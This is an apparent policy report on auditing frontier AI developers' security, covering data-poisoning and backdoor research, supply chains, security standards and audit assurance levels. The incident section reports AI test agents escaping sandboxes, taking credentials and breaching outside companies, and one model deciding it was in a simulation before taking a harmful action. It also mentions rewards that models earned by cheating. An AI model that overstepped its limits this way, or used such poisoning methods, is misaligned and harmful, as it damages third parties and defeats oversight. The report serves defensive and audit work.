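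The headline figure can be far higher than the success rate on a single attempt. If the attempts were independent, an agent that produced the command 8 per cent of the time would score about 93 per cent over 32 attempts. The result also depended heavily on the design of the attack. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model scored only 10.5 per cent. When the team cut the poison to 2,500 documents, this weaker version worked on 1.4 per cent of requests, in a single training run. The main experiment used 200 times as much poison, equivalent to about 500,000 documents of the same length, so making an agent run hostile commands reliably seems to take far more effort than making one produce gibberish.

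The two 2026 studies measured different things, which may explain why they disagree. Graf and colleagues planted a mild opinion that affected every answer. Hu and colleagues planted a specific rule about a trigger, which may have survived clean training because nothing in that training contradicted it. Neither team tested a model near the frontier. Until someone does, a developer should not count on later training to remove a backdoor.

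Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so an attacker needs to change less. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers used a dataset of 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught a model to refuse harmful requests. They altered 90 of those 4,500 (2 per cent), and attacks then succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time when the trigger was present.

Filters are a weak defence against poisoned training data that looks ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones and tried several filtering methods. Most versions of the filters caught none of the poison. The best scored 0.378, on a scale where 1 means finding all the poison with no false alarms, and missed most of the poisoned examples.

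Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed in *Phantom Transfer* that a preference can pass from one model to another even after the training data is filtered. They told one model to love a subject, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to everyday questions. They then deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the subject. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. None of 11 data-level defences reliably prevented this, including having another model paraphrase every answer and giving the filter a full description of the attack.

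In that experiment, the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number, and most of the datasets were entirely poisoned. A developer that buys a whole fine-tuning set from one vendor is therefore more exposed than one that mixes several sources. Draganov and colleagues recommend both recording where data came from and testing the finished model, although their own tests only sometimes detected the planted preference.

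### What the records prove

CISA's *AI Data Security* introduces joint advice on data security that American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies published in May 2025. The agencies advise organisations to keep a signed database of data sources, compute hashes when storing and moving files, and sign each revision, according to the summary in Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre*. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the hash. Reproducible filtering adds a further check, because running the same code on the same input should produce exactly the same dataset.

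| Record | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the one whose hash the company recorded | That the file was clean then, or that nobody replaced both file and hash |
| Signature on a revision | Someone with the signing key approved that version | That the signer read it, or that nobody stole the key |
| Provenance record | Where and when the company says it obtained the data | That the source was honest |
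| Reproducible filtering | Nobody added or removed documents between the recorded input and the final dataset | That the filter recognises poison |

These records work well against an employee or intruder who changes the data after collection, but do very little against a stranger who poisons a website before the company downloads it, because the hash of a poisoned page is still valid. If the example developer later learns that a site was hostile, it can still use the provenance records to find every document from that site and every model trained on them.

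An auditor is unlikely to find poisoned documents by reading samples of the data. A dataset of 17 trillion tokens contains about ten billion documents of average length. If 250 are poisoned, a random sample of a million documents has roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of including one. The auditor should therefore examine how data enters the pipeline and who can change it.

An auditor can pick 20 files from the final training set and ask the company to trace each one to its source, then rerun the filters on a slice of the raw data and compare hashes. She should ask for a list of every person, program and AI agent that can write to the data after filtering, and for the share of the fine-tuning examples that each vendor supplied. The company can also plant harmless marked documents at a vendor, with the vendor's consent, to count how many reach the training set. The auditor should also ask for the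 results of backdoor tests on the finished model, though a clean result doesn't prove that the model has no backdoors.

### Software that other people write

A training run depends on thousands of pieces of outside software, and each can alter the model or open a way into the cluster. The NSA's March 2026 guidance on AI supply chains covers data, models, software, hardware, infrastructure and outside services, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. The guidance recommends registries of trusted models and a bill of materials, which lists the components in a system. When someone finds a flaw in a component, the company can use the list to quickly see which machines have that component, though the list doesn't show that a component is safe.

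Developers often keep a package mirror, an internal server with copies of public software libraries. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that its research machines used mirrors to install software with less direct contact with the outside world. A mirror lets defenders check each library once, but it is also an attractive target because a tampered library would reach every machine that installs it from there.

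The build system, which turns source code into runnable programs, needs the same protection. An intruder who controls it can add code to the training program after two engineers have reviewed and approved a change. A reproducible build exposes such tampering, because a second, separate machine should produce an identical program from the same source. It won't expose malicious code that was already in the source.

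AI agents can also attack the software supply chain. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its Mythos 5 model recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar.

The auditor should ask for the bill of materials for one recent training run and choose a library from it. The company should be able to show who approved the version used, which machines installed it, and how long it would take to remove it everywhere. The auditor should also ask who can add packages to the company's package mirror, and have the company rebuild one program on a separate machine. The bill of materials should include any model that writes, labels or filters training data, since *Phantom Transfer* shows that a model can pass on preferences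 through harmless-looking text.

### The 2026 incidents

Developers test agents in sandboxes, isolated computers where the agent can run programs without affecting anything else. When they test hacking ability, they often switch off the model's safeguards to see what it could do without them.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that handle its datasets, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a customer's application on another cloud platform and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's customer data and products were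 unaffected.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use a shared service to exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. After an outage in early July, responders repaired the affected service and restarted the tests within days, although the leaders in charge did not yet understand what the agents had been doing. The company detected the wider activity on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the first observation.

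Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew the same conclusion from OpenAI's report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

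Anthropic's incidents took place in other organisations' test environments. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems from an outside evaluator's environment. The earliest dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to the Casar letter, until the company reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure. Days after Anthropic's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour.

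Both companies made broad changes:

- **Networks.** OpenAI restricted outgoing connections from its research clusters and put two independent layers of network isolation around risky work. Anthropic had already begun setting its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and reducing the number of accounts with standing access to weights.
- **Sandboxes.** OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for untrusted code and is restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can reach. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes.
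- **Monitoring.** Anthropic built an automated check that blocks an agent's attempt to escape and ends the task. OpenAI requires monitoring of agents' written reasoning in tool-using training and tests of its strongest models.
- **Authority to stop.** At OpenAI, responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company already knew about this incident when it improved its monitors, so the claim is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

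### Which agent systems to designate

On the example developer's rating scale, a sandbox might score 1 for every kind of harm, since it holds little more than a test question and a disposable computer. The package mirror might also score 1, because its libraries are public. But every training job installs software from the mirror, so anyone who controls it can change the cluster. The mirror therefore inherits the cluster's score of 3, and so does a sandbox whose agents have permission to alter the mirror.

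Tracing access in this way still misses harm to outsiders, because the scale measures only harm to the developer's models and work. The main victim in July was another company. The example developer should add a fourth rating for harm to outsiders and give a 3 to any place where a model with strong hacking abilities and reduced safeguards can run code. A sandbox would then be security-critical even if it had no route to the weights.

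Agent credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let agents use other systems, get the same rating as the systems they give access to. Each agent should have its own credential, valid for one task. If hundreds of agents share a credential, investigators can't easily tell which agent took a particular action, and cancelling the credential stops all of them.

The list should also include the tasks that the company gives its agents. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from that group. Agents that had no legitimate way to finish a task kept looking for other ways. Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month in April, and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards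 that a model could earn by cheating. Anyone who can edit these tasks can influence what the model learns, so the tasks need the same signatures and access limits as other training data.

Outside evaluators' sandboxes should also be designated, although the developer doesn't own them. Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to block internet access by default, check the sandbox before every test, confirm that each task has a solution, state the permitted targets in the instructions, and monitor the agent throughout. Its company-wide security effort that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

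Strict isolation makes some research harder because agents often need software packages or web pages to do useful work, and a test without them may underestimate what a model can do. So OpenAI still allows some research workloads, case by case, to fetch live web pages through a controlled service. The strictest rules should apply where a model has dangerous skills and few safeguards. An agent that tidies spreadsheets can have more freedom, as long as it cannot reach anything in the top tier.

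An auditor should start with a list of every place where a model can run code, including partners' machines. For each place, she should ask which models are allowed there, what credentials they have, every destination they can reach, when the isolation was last checked and what the check found, and who can stop the work at any hour. She can then choose a sandbox that supposedly has no internet access and have the company try to contact a harmless server she controls from inside it. She should also read a sample of old alerts that staff dismissed, particularly any after which a test continued, and ask who made the decision and what they knew at the time.

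## Which security standards to audit against

An auditor might find that 1,000 people can open the example developer's checkpoint store, but she needs a standard to decide whether the company has failed. The available standards differ greatly in how much they let the company decide, and passing some of them is weak evidence that model weights are safe.

### What makes a standard auditable

Hardly any company will fail a standard that requires "appropriate" access to checkpoints, because each company decides what is appropriate. If the standard instead allows at most 20 people to copy checkpoints from any storage the company owns or rents, the auditor knows which storage to check and can fail a company that exceeds the limit.

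She also needs to know which attacker the limit is meant to stop. A limit of 20 people may be sensible against a criminal group that can offer bribes but much too loose against an intelligence service. Finally, she needs a way to test the limit. She could read the list of permissions, or she could have someone outside the 20 try to copy a dummy checkpoint, which might succeed through an old administrator account that the list omits.

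RAND observes that general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels towards letting each organisation define its own needs, and that organisations then reach very different ideas of what is secure. But a very prescriptive standard can draw attention away from weaknesses it doesn't list. An auditor can get most of the benefit of both approaches by checking a fixed minimum first and then giving skilled testers time to attack however they like.

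| Standard | Scope | Can a control fail? | Stated attacker | Test for each control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | The company chooses | Yes, but the company selects the controls | None | The certifier decides |
| SOC 2 | The company chooses the service | Yes, but the company writes the controls | None | The accountant designs the tests and reports the results |
| NIST SP 800-53 | The organisation draws the system's boundary | Yes, once someone fills in the blanks | None | A companion guide supplies them |
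| RAND's 2024 benchmarks | Model weights in five environments | Many can | OC1 to OC5 | Very few |
| SL5 standard, version 0.1 | Models the company designates, with related research, inputs and outputs | Many can, but some key numbers are missing | OC5 | Only for the underlying NIST controls |
| EU Code of Practice | Models with systemic risk, until release of their weights | Some can, but the company may substitute equivalents | The company decides, within limits | None |
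| Developers' own frameworks | The company chooses | Varies | Usually | Rarely |

### ISO 27001 and SOC 2

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It requires a company to identify its risks, choose controls to address them, and check that the controls work. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, and a company may leave out any that it can justify excluding. Certification lasts three years, with shorter checks in between.

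A certificate proves that the company has a working process for managing security within the stated scope. The example developer could certify its customer API and leave out the training cluster. It could also include the cluster, decide that the risk of a foreign state stealing checkpoints is acceptable, and still pass if it followed its own process for accepting risks.

SOC 2 is a report in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Every report covers security, and the company can add other categories, such as availability and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report is much more useful because it also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

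The weakness is that the company writes the controls it is audited against. If the example developer promises that a manager will review access to checkpoints every quarter, the accountant looks for four reviews a year, and would find them even if all four approved access for the same 1,000 people.

These schemes are still worth having for ordinary systems. They tend to catch lapses such as accounts that still work after an employee has left, and many break-ins start with lapses of that kind.

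### What the general standards miss

The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards, including ISO 27001, SOC 2 and several from NIST, with the design of clusters that train frontier models. It concluded that they work well in the environments they were written for, but that nobody designed them for AI training. Apart from the unchecked traffic between chips and the powerful management network, it found these gaps:

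- **Checkpoints.** Existing standards don't sufficiently cover their integrity or who can access them.
- **Hardware.** Chips, network cards and switches all run firmware that the developer has to trust, and so few companies sell AI hardware that buyers have little power to demand better security.
- **Detection and response.** Ordinary monitoring may not keep up with the volume of data, and defenders may hesitate to isolate machines because lost computing time is so expensive.
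- **Emanations.** Data-centre standards rarely require enough protection against spies who read a machine's radio or electrical signals, except at classified sites.
- **Vocabulary.** Companies have no shared terms for events such as weight theft, checkpoint tampering or sabotage of a training run.

This comparison is between documents and a type of building, so it doesn't show that certified data centres suffer more break-ins. A good assessor could cover some of these gaps under a general standard, for example by treating a checkpoint as a very sensitive backup. But assessors aren't required to do this, and a company that wanted an easy audit could choose one who wouldn't.

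The foundation proposes overlays rather than a new standard. An overlay takes an existing catalogue of controls and adds, adjusts or fills in requirements for one kind of system. The foundation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems, writing down where AI clusters need something different, and treating checkpoint stores as highly privileged systems. Developers would also agree on names for AI incidents and prepare a response plan for each.

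### NIST's catalogue and its unfinished AI overlays

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than 1,000 controls and enhancements in 20 families. US federal agencies generally select their controls from it, according to MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report*. NIST also publishes three baselines, ready-made selections of controls for systems rated low, moderate or high under FIPS 199.

Many of the controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. AC-3(2), for example, requires two people to authorise certain actions, but the organisation decides which actions. If the example developer wrote "deleting the checkpoint store" in the blank, it would comply while letting one person copy every checkpoint. SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent data exfiltration and test its defences, but the organisation decides how often to test. Neither control is included even in the high baseline, so a system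 can meet that baseline even if no second person has to approve copying and nobody tests the defences against exfiltration.

The catalogue is especially useful to auditors because its companion, SP 800-53A, describes what to examine, whom to interview and what to test for each control. NIST (2025) has also drafted a method for finding controls that software can test automatically, which would help with monitoring between audits.

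NIST has been working on AI overlays since 2025. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025), lists five planned use cases, including one for AI developers. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". As of its 20 October update, the page listed only a concept paper and an annotated outline.

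The outline that NIST (2026) prepared for a January workshop sets out five volumes. NIST planned to release drafts of the first two by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The volume for AI developers is fourth in the planned order. The outline's examples are a company that predicts when machines will need repair and another that screens job applicants, and both do work very different from training a frontier model.

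In the outline, NIST also assumes that the organisation has applied the moderate baseline, whereas the Foundation for American Innovation recommends the high one. The high baseline is right for the example developer's checkpoint store, because the store has the top rating for all three kinds of harm. NIST has said it will reconsider the assumption. Even a finished overlay would be voluntary, and NIST tells organisations they can use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

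Several other NIST drafts overlap with this work:

- NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2025) adapts 60 controls to supercomputers, also starting from the moderate baseline.
- SP 800-239, the draft on AI data centres, was open for comment until 25 September 2026. Mondaq describes it as groundwork for later guidelines, and notes that NIST's voluntary publications often end up in government contracts.
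- The preliminary Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 gives the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework a priority from 1 to 3, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. That can help a company plan its work, but an outcome is much harder to pass or fail than a control.

An auditor who wants to use SP 800-53 before NIST finishes its own AI overlay will have to agree on an interim one with the developer or regulator. She can take most of the interim overlay's AI-specific content from RAND.

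### RAND's benchmarks

Each of RAND's five security levels includes everything in the levels below it. RAND also refers to outside standards at several points, so a company can reuse audits it has already passed.

| Level | Examples of what it adds | Outside standards it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Login with a second factor, access logs, internal security reviews | First stage of CISA's "zero trust" model, in which systems do not trust a user just for being on the company network |
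| SL2 | Physical login keys, outside reviews, rewards for people who report flaws | Second stage of the CISA model; NIST's secure software framework |
| SL3 | Decoy systems that reveal intruders, comparison of machines with a known-good copy, an elite outside attack team with access to designs and code | Third stage of the CISA model; NIST SP 800-171 |
| SL4 | A team that can find zero-days itself, vetting of investors, automated attempts to smuggle out weights | Final stage of the CISA model; FedRAMP High, the strictest US baseline for unclassified government cloud services |
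| SL5 | Mathematical verification of key hardware, no way to recover lost encryption keys, responses that always take the same time | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret compartmented information |

RAND wrote that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It intended them to show whether a company consistently falls short of what experts expect, and accepted that a company might reach the same goal in slightly different ways. Some entries, such as "significant investment in advanced security systems" at SL4, are too vague for an auditor to show that a company has failed to meet them. RAND's 2026 list of 262 controls for SL3 is a better basis for an audit.

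Passing an SL3 audit is good evidence that a company could keep a criminal group or an ordinary insider from stealing its model weights, but auditors need a separate standard for sabotage and recovery.

### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026 and revised it on 4 June, according to Thiergart and colleagues. The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53 with 43 controls in 10 families. For each control, Thiergart and colleagues reprint NIST's text and add guidance for protecting frontier models from the most capable states.

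The design puts all sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, it confines the weights to "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Researchers and AI agents can try out unreviewed code elsewhere on the network, in confined environments.

Links between buildings need two encryption devices in series, from different makers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Outside data stays in a separate staging area until software has screened it for poisoning and other attacks, and people review what the software flags.

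The standard has a very clear attacker, and many of its controls can fail. An auditor can see whether an entrance has two interlocking doors or whether a chip accepts unsigned firmware. But other parts are hard to audit:

- It sets no number for the enclave's outgoing data limit, although that limit is supposed to hold even if every other defence fails.
- Ten of the 43 controls do little more than refer to NIST's supply-chain guide, SP 800-161.
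- The company decides which models the standard covers, and its own security chief or site security manager accredits the facility. The drafters themselves question whether self-accreditation provides meaningful assurance.
- It has no measures specific to a misaligned AI model, though many of its defences against spies would also help contain one.

The standard is also deliberately incomplete, covering only measures that take years to prepare. Later versions will build on the Pentagon's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret data. A company that met all 43 controls would have shown that it had the buildings, hardware and staff for SL5, but it could still fall short by, for example, installing software updates late.

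### The EU Code and developers' own frameworks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps define the "adequate" cybersecurity that the AI Act requires. Signing is voluntary, and a company can use compliance with the code to show that it complies with the Act. Each signatory must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. It must also consider other attackers it expects, given what its models can do.

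The code then lists measures, such as a register of every place that holds the weights, encryption, tightly controlled software access and independent security reviews. A company may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. The duty ends when the company publishes or securely deletes the weights, and doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

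A company that passes an audit under the code therefore shows that it chose a security goal and took reasonable steps to meet it. Companies can choose different goals, so two signatories may both comply even if only one defends against foreign intelligence services.

Developers' frameworks usually tie security to what a model can do. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended protection broadly in line with SL2 for models that could help people carry out serious cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. The SL5 Task Force's main case for SL5 is a developer approaching fully automated AI research, so it sets the standard one level higher than Google DeepMind did for the same situation.

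An audit against a company's own framework usefully shows whether the company kept its commitments, but the company can change those commitments. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 security standard, it amended the standard to no longer cover threats from sophisticated insiders, such as staff with lasting access to systems that process model weights. The change may have been a sensible correction to an unrealistic target, but an auditor should always record which version of a framework she used and what changed since the last one.

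### One checkpoint store under each standard

The example developer's latest training run left 540 checkpoints of two terabytes each, or slightly more than a petabyte in total. The table shows what each standard would mean for the system that stores them.

| Standard | What it would require | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | A risk assessment, an owner for the store, justified controls | Whether the store is in scope, and how much risk is acceptable |
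| SOC 2 Type 2 | Evidence that the company's own access and backup rules worked over the period | Whether the rules are strict enough |
| SP 800-53, high baseline | Least privilege, logging, encryption, backups at another site, restoration tests | Two-person approval for copying; exfiltration tests |
| RAND SL3 | Few central copies, approval by several people, restricted software access, testing by elite attackers | Protection against tampering, and speed of recovery |
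| SL5 standard | An isolated enclave in a shielded room, two-person control, a hardware limit on outgoing data | The size of that limit, and most everyday controls |
| EU Code | A register of copies, encryption, access monitoring, outside review | Which states, if any, the company must resist |
| Company framework | Whatever the company promised for a model this capable | Anything it left out or later removed |

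SP 800-53 covers backups and recovery, and RAND's SL3 covers theft in much more detail, so the two complement each other well. Even together, they lack a specific check that nobody has altered a checkpoint, such as a signature that the cluster verifies before it resumes training.

The requirements can also conflict. The high baseline calls for backups at another site, but the SL5 standard allows covered weights only in enclaves, so a second site would need its own enclave. The shielded building for it would be the main expense. The company couldn't send full checkpoints there over the network because they would exceed the enclave's data limit, so staff would have to carry encrypted drives. This is fairly practical, since one two-terabyte drive a day carries as much data as a continuous link at about 185 megabits a second.

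### Why SL5 takes years to prepare

The task force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Under its plan, a developer could then put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to, but only if it had started preparing its buildings, hardware and staff long before.

Buildings take so long because the rooms must meet rules that US intelligence agencies use for their most secret work. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier against sound and radio signals, pipes and cables must pass through without weakening it, and windows are normally forbidden. Server racks that process covered weights need further shielding of 100 decibels, which reduces a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. Adding this shielding to a finished data centre could mean emptying it first.

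AI chips need security features that engineers have to include before manufacturing. A chip must be able to block its host computer from reading its memory, encrypt its traffic with other chips, prove which firmware it is running and resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for some of this protection, and that chip makers don't claim their commercial designs resist physical attacks. A developer that waits to see the next chip before requesting changes will be too late to get them into that generation.

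The standard also sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level can enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Keeping two of them in one room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine people on 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays. The company must interview these people and their references, screen them again every 13 months, and check whether the laws of states such as California and Illinois allow the monitoring it plans.

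Every terminal on the protected network must be inside a protected room. Under a literal reading of the staffing rules, each researcher who uses the network therefore needs either the highest clearance, which is meant for the few people who look after the weights, or a constant escort. A company with 500 such researchers would have to clear far more people than it wanted to or hire many escorts. The next version of the rules should probably let researchers with a lower clearance enter rooms that don't contain weights.

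### Whether to start now

The best argument for starting now is that SL5 may otherwise be unavailable when a government wants it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the current path, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. If a government then decided that models capable of this needed the strongest protection, developers would have no suitable buildings to house them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities. The programme is meant to make SL5 available if it becomes strategically important, without committing anyone to use it.

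The first objection is cost. The SL5 standard contains no cost estimate, but shielded buildings with duplicate equipment will clearly be expensive. Whether they are worth it depends on how likely the company is to need them. Suppose, for illustration, that the company has a one-in-five chance of needing SL5 by 2029, and that being unprepared would then cost it $5 billion. Preparation that avoided that loss would be worth up to $1 billion today. Even if the probability were much lower, it would make sense to take the cheap steps, such as putting security features in chip contracts, choosing sites with room for a guarded perimeter, and designing floors that can carry shielding. Shielding an entire data centre now is much harder to justify.

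Another objection is that SL5 would slow research. Researchers could not write and run code interactively next to the weights, and they would have to leave their phones outside. Work that examines a model's internals would suffer most. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like these. The drafters reduce the problem by allowing faster experiments outside the enclaves, but nobody has published evidence of how well researchers can work this way. The SL5 team is building mock data centres with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training programme. Trials there could provide that evidence, and developers should see the results before they move whole research teams into the enclaves.

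The most serious objection is that no commercial site can resist a state that makes it a top priority. Some of RAND's experts believed this about every system. The SL5 drafters concede that private vetting is inherently limited, that current detection of poisoned data is insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and that they don't know whether long-distance links can be made safe, even with two encryption devices. A company can't read intelligence files on its job applicants, so without a government's help it may never match a government at finding spies.

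But this is mainly an argument against claiming to have reached SL5. The same measures would hinder ordinary state operations, which are far more common than top-priority ones. A hardware limit on outgoing data helps even against a spy whom vetting missed. Developers should therefore start on the measures with long lead times, and auditors should report which measures are in place without certifying anyone as "SL5".

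RAND generally advises companies to finish one security level before spending heavily on the next, except for measures that take too long to put off. For example, a developer that hasn't yet secured its contractors' accounts should do so before it buys shielded racks.

### Matching the standard to the tier

For each system, the auditor should use the least demanding standard that covers the harms the system could cause and the strongest attacker likely to target it.

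| Final rating | Standard for the audit |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | ISO 27001 or SOC 2 Type 2, with the whole company in scope |
| 2 | SP 800-53, moderate baseline |
| 3 for disclosure | SP 800-53, high baseline, plus RAND's SL3 controls; SL4 measures if foreign intelligence services are likely to want it |
| 3 for alteration | SP 800-53, high baseline, plus signatures on data, code and checkpoints |
| 3 for loss | SP 800-53, high baseline, plus a timed recovery test |

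A system with several ratings of 3 needs all the matching additions. The login system inherited its ratings, so the controls on who can grant access matter most there, and rules about storing weights don't apply. For a new building or chip order, the company should add the SL5 standard's long-lead requirements if it expects to keep models there that could automate AI research. The EU Code and the company's own framework also apply, and where two limits differ, the auditor should use the stricter one.

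Before the audit starts, someone other than the developer should approve the numbers that fill the blanks. For the example developer's checkpoint store, they might be:

- At most 20 people can copy a checkpoint, and each copy needs a second approver.
- Research accounts can take out no more than two gigabytes a year in total, which is 1 per cent of a tenth of the model's size.
- The cluster refuses any checkpoint without a valid signature.
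- Staff can restore a month-old checkpoint within three days.

The checkpoint store should meet RAND's SL3 now, since the leading developers are already close to it. But foreign states are likely to want these checkpoints, so the auditor should also list every missing SL4 measure and ask the company to set a date for putting each one in place.

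## How to carry out the audit

The example developer now has a list of top-tier systems, a standard for each, and the specific numbers each standard requires. An outside auditor must still check whether the company meets those standards. Several choices made before she examines any logs help determine how much others can rely on her opinion.

### Scope and attacker

The auditor and the company first write down which systems, dates and harms the audit covers. An audit of the weight store alone is cheaper, takes weeks rather than months and leaves time for deep testing. But people tend to read a good result for one part as a good result for the whole company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, a company may show the auditor the best-guarded of its many models, or have a well-built customer API but exposed training machines and code repositories.

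A reasonable compromise is to look briefly at the whole company, test the top tier thoroughly, and add a random sample of the systems the company left off its list. The contract should also let the auditor widen the scope without a long negotiation when she finds something, such as a checkpoint in a partner's cloud.

The auditor and the company also have to agree which attacker the defences should stop. The company will prefer a weak one, because the audit is then easier to pass. An audit against OC5 is not much use either, since every developer would fail and nobody would learn which failures matter most. It is usually best to audit against the strongest attacker the company claims it can stop, and to list the defences the company still lacks against the next strongest.

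A private testing team can't fully imitate a state attacker, because it has no stock of zero-days and can't legally bribe staff. The auditor can partly make up for this by giving the testers a head start, such as an administrator's password, and seeing how far they get.

### Independence and access

The auditor should not have designed the defences, own shares in the company or be hoping for a job there. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't seek out a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms in either direction. Strict rules shrink the pool of qualified auditors, because many of the people who understand training clusters have worked for a developer. One option is to let recent employees advise the audit team but not sign its opinion.

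The auditor then needs to see the company's secrets without taking them away. If the company sends her copies, she can work quickly and privately, but her own firm becomes a target. If she works on a monitored laptop in the company's office, the secrets stay there, but the company can watch what she looks at and clean up problems before she reaches them. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure environments in which the company can neither observe nor influence her tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out software for this, though only on small systems outside production. For now, the practical approach is to work on site and divide the material among the team. One auditor sees the network diagrams and another sees the staff records, so that neither has all the sensitive information.

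The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, is the most detailed American proposal on access. It would give auditors timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records. Companies could impose only narrow security rules, and auditors would have to describe any important limit on their access in their reports.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. A company sometimes has legitimate reasons to refuse, such as privacy law, so they also propose an independent mediator to settle disputes quickly.

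### How much assurance to buy

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much an auditor has seen and how much others can rely on her conclusion. Brundage and colleagues estimated the costs themselves, and only roughly.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | Example of a permitted conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several model versions through an API, an organisation chart, written statements from the company | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
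| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals of key systems, sampled logs, computing records, past incidents, interviews across teams | The company followed its own release rule for this model | Problems in systems she did not sample; hidden training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Collusion; tampered monitoring tools or hardware |
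| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

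AAL-1 is poorly suited to security audits because it centres on testing a model through an API, which reveals almost nothing about who can copy the weights. The auditor would mostly have to believe the company on that question. An audit of top-tier systems should therefore aim for AAL-2. Price is a weak objection, since $1 million would rent the example developer's cluster for only 25 hours. The demands on staff time and the extra exposure of secrets are more serious drawbacks.

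An AAL-2 auditor can catch carelessness and cherry-picked evidence, but probably not a determined cover-up. Her report should state this limit plainly, especially if a government plans to rely on the report's findings.

### Internal and outside auditors

Banks and listed companies usually have an internal audit team as well as outside auditors. The head of the internal team reports to the board, not to the managers whose work the team checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines three ways a developer could set up such a team: staff it with employees, hire an outside firm, or appoint an internal head who brings in specialists.

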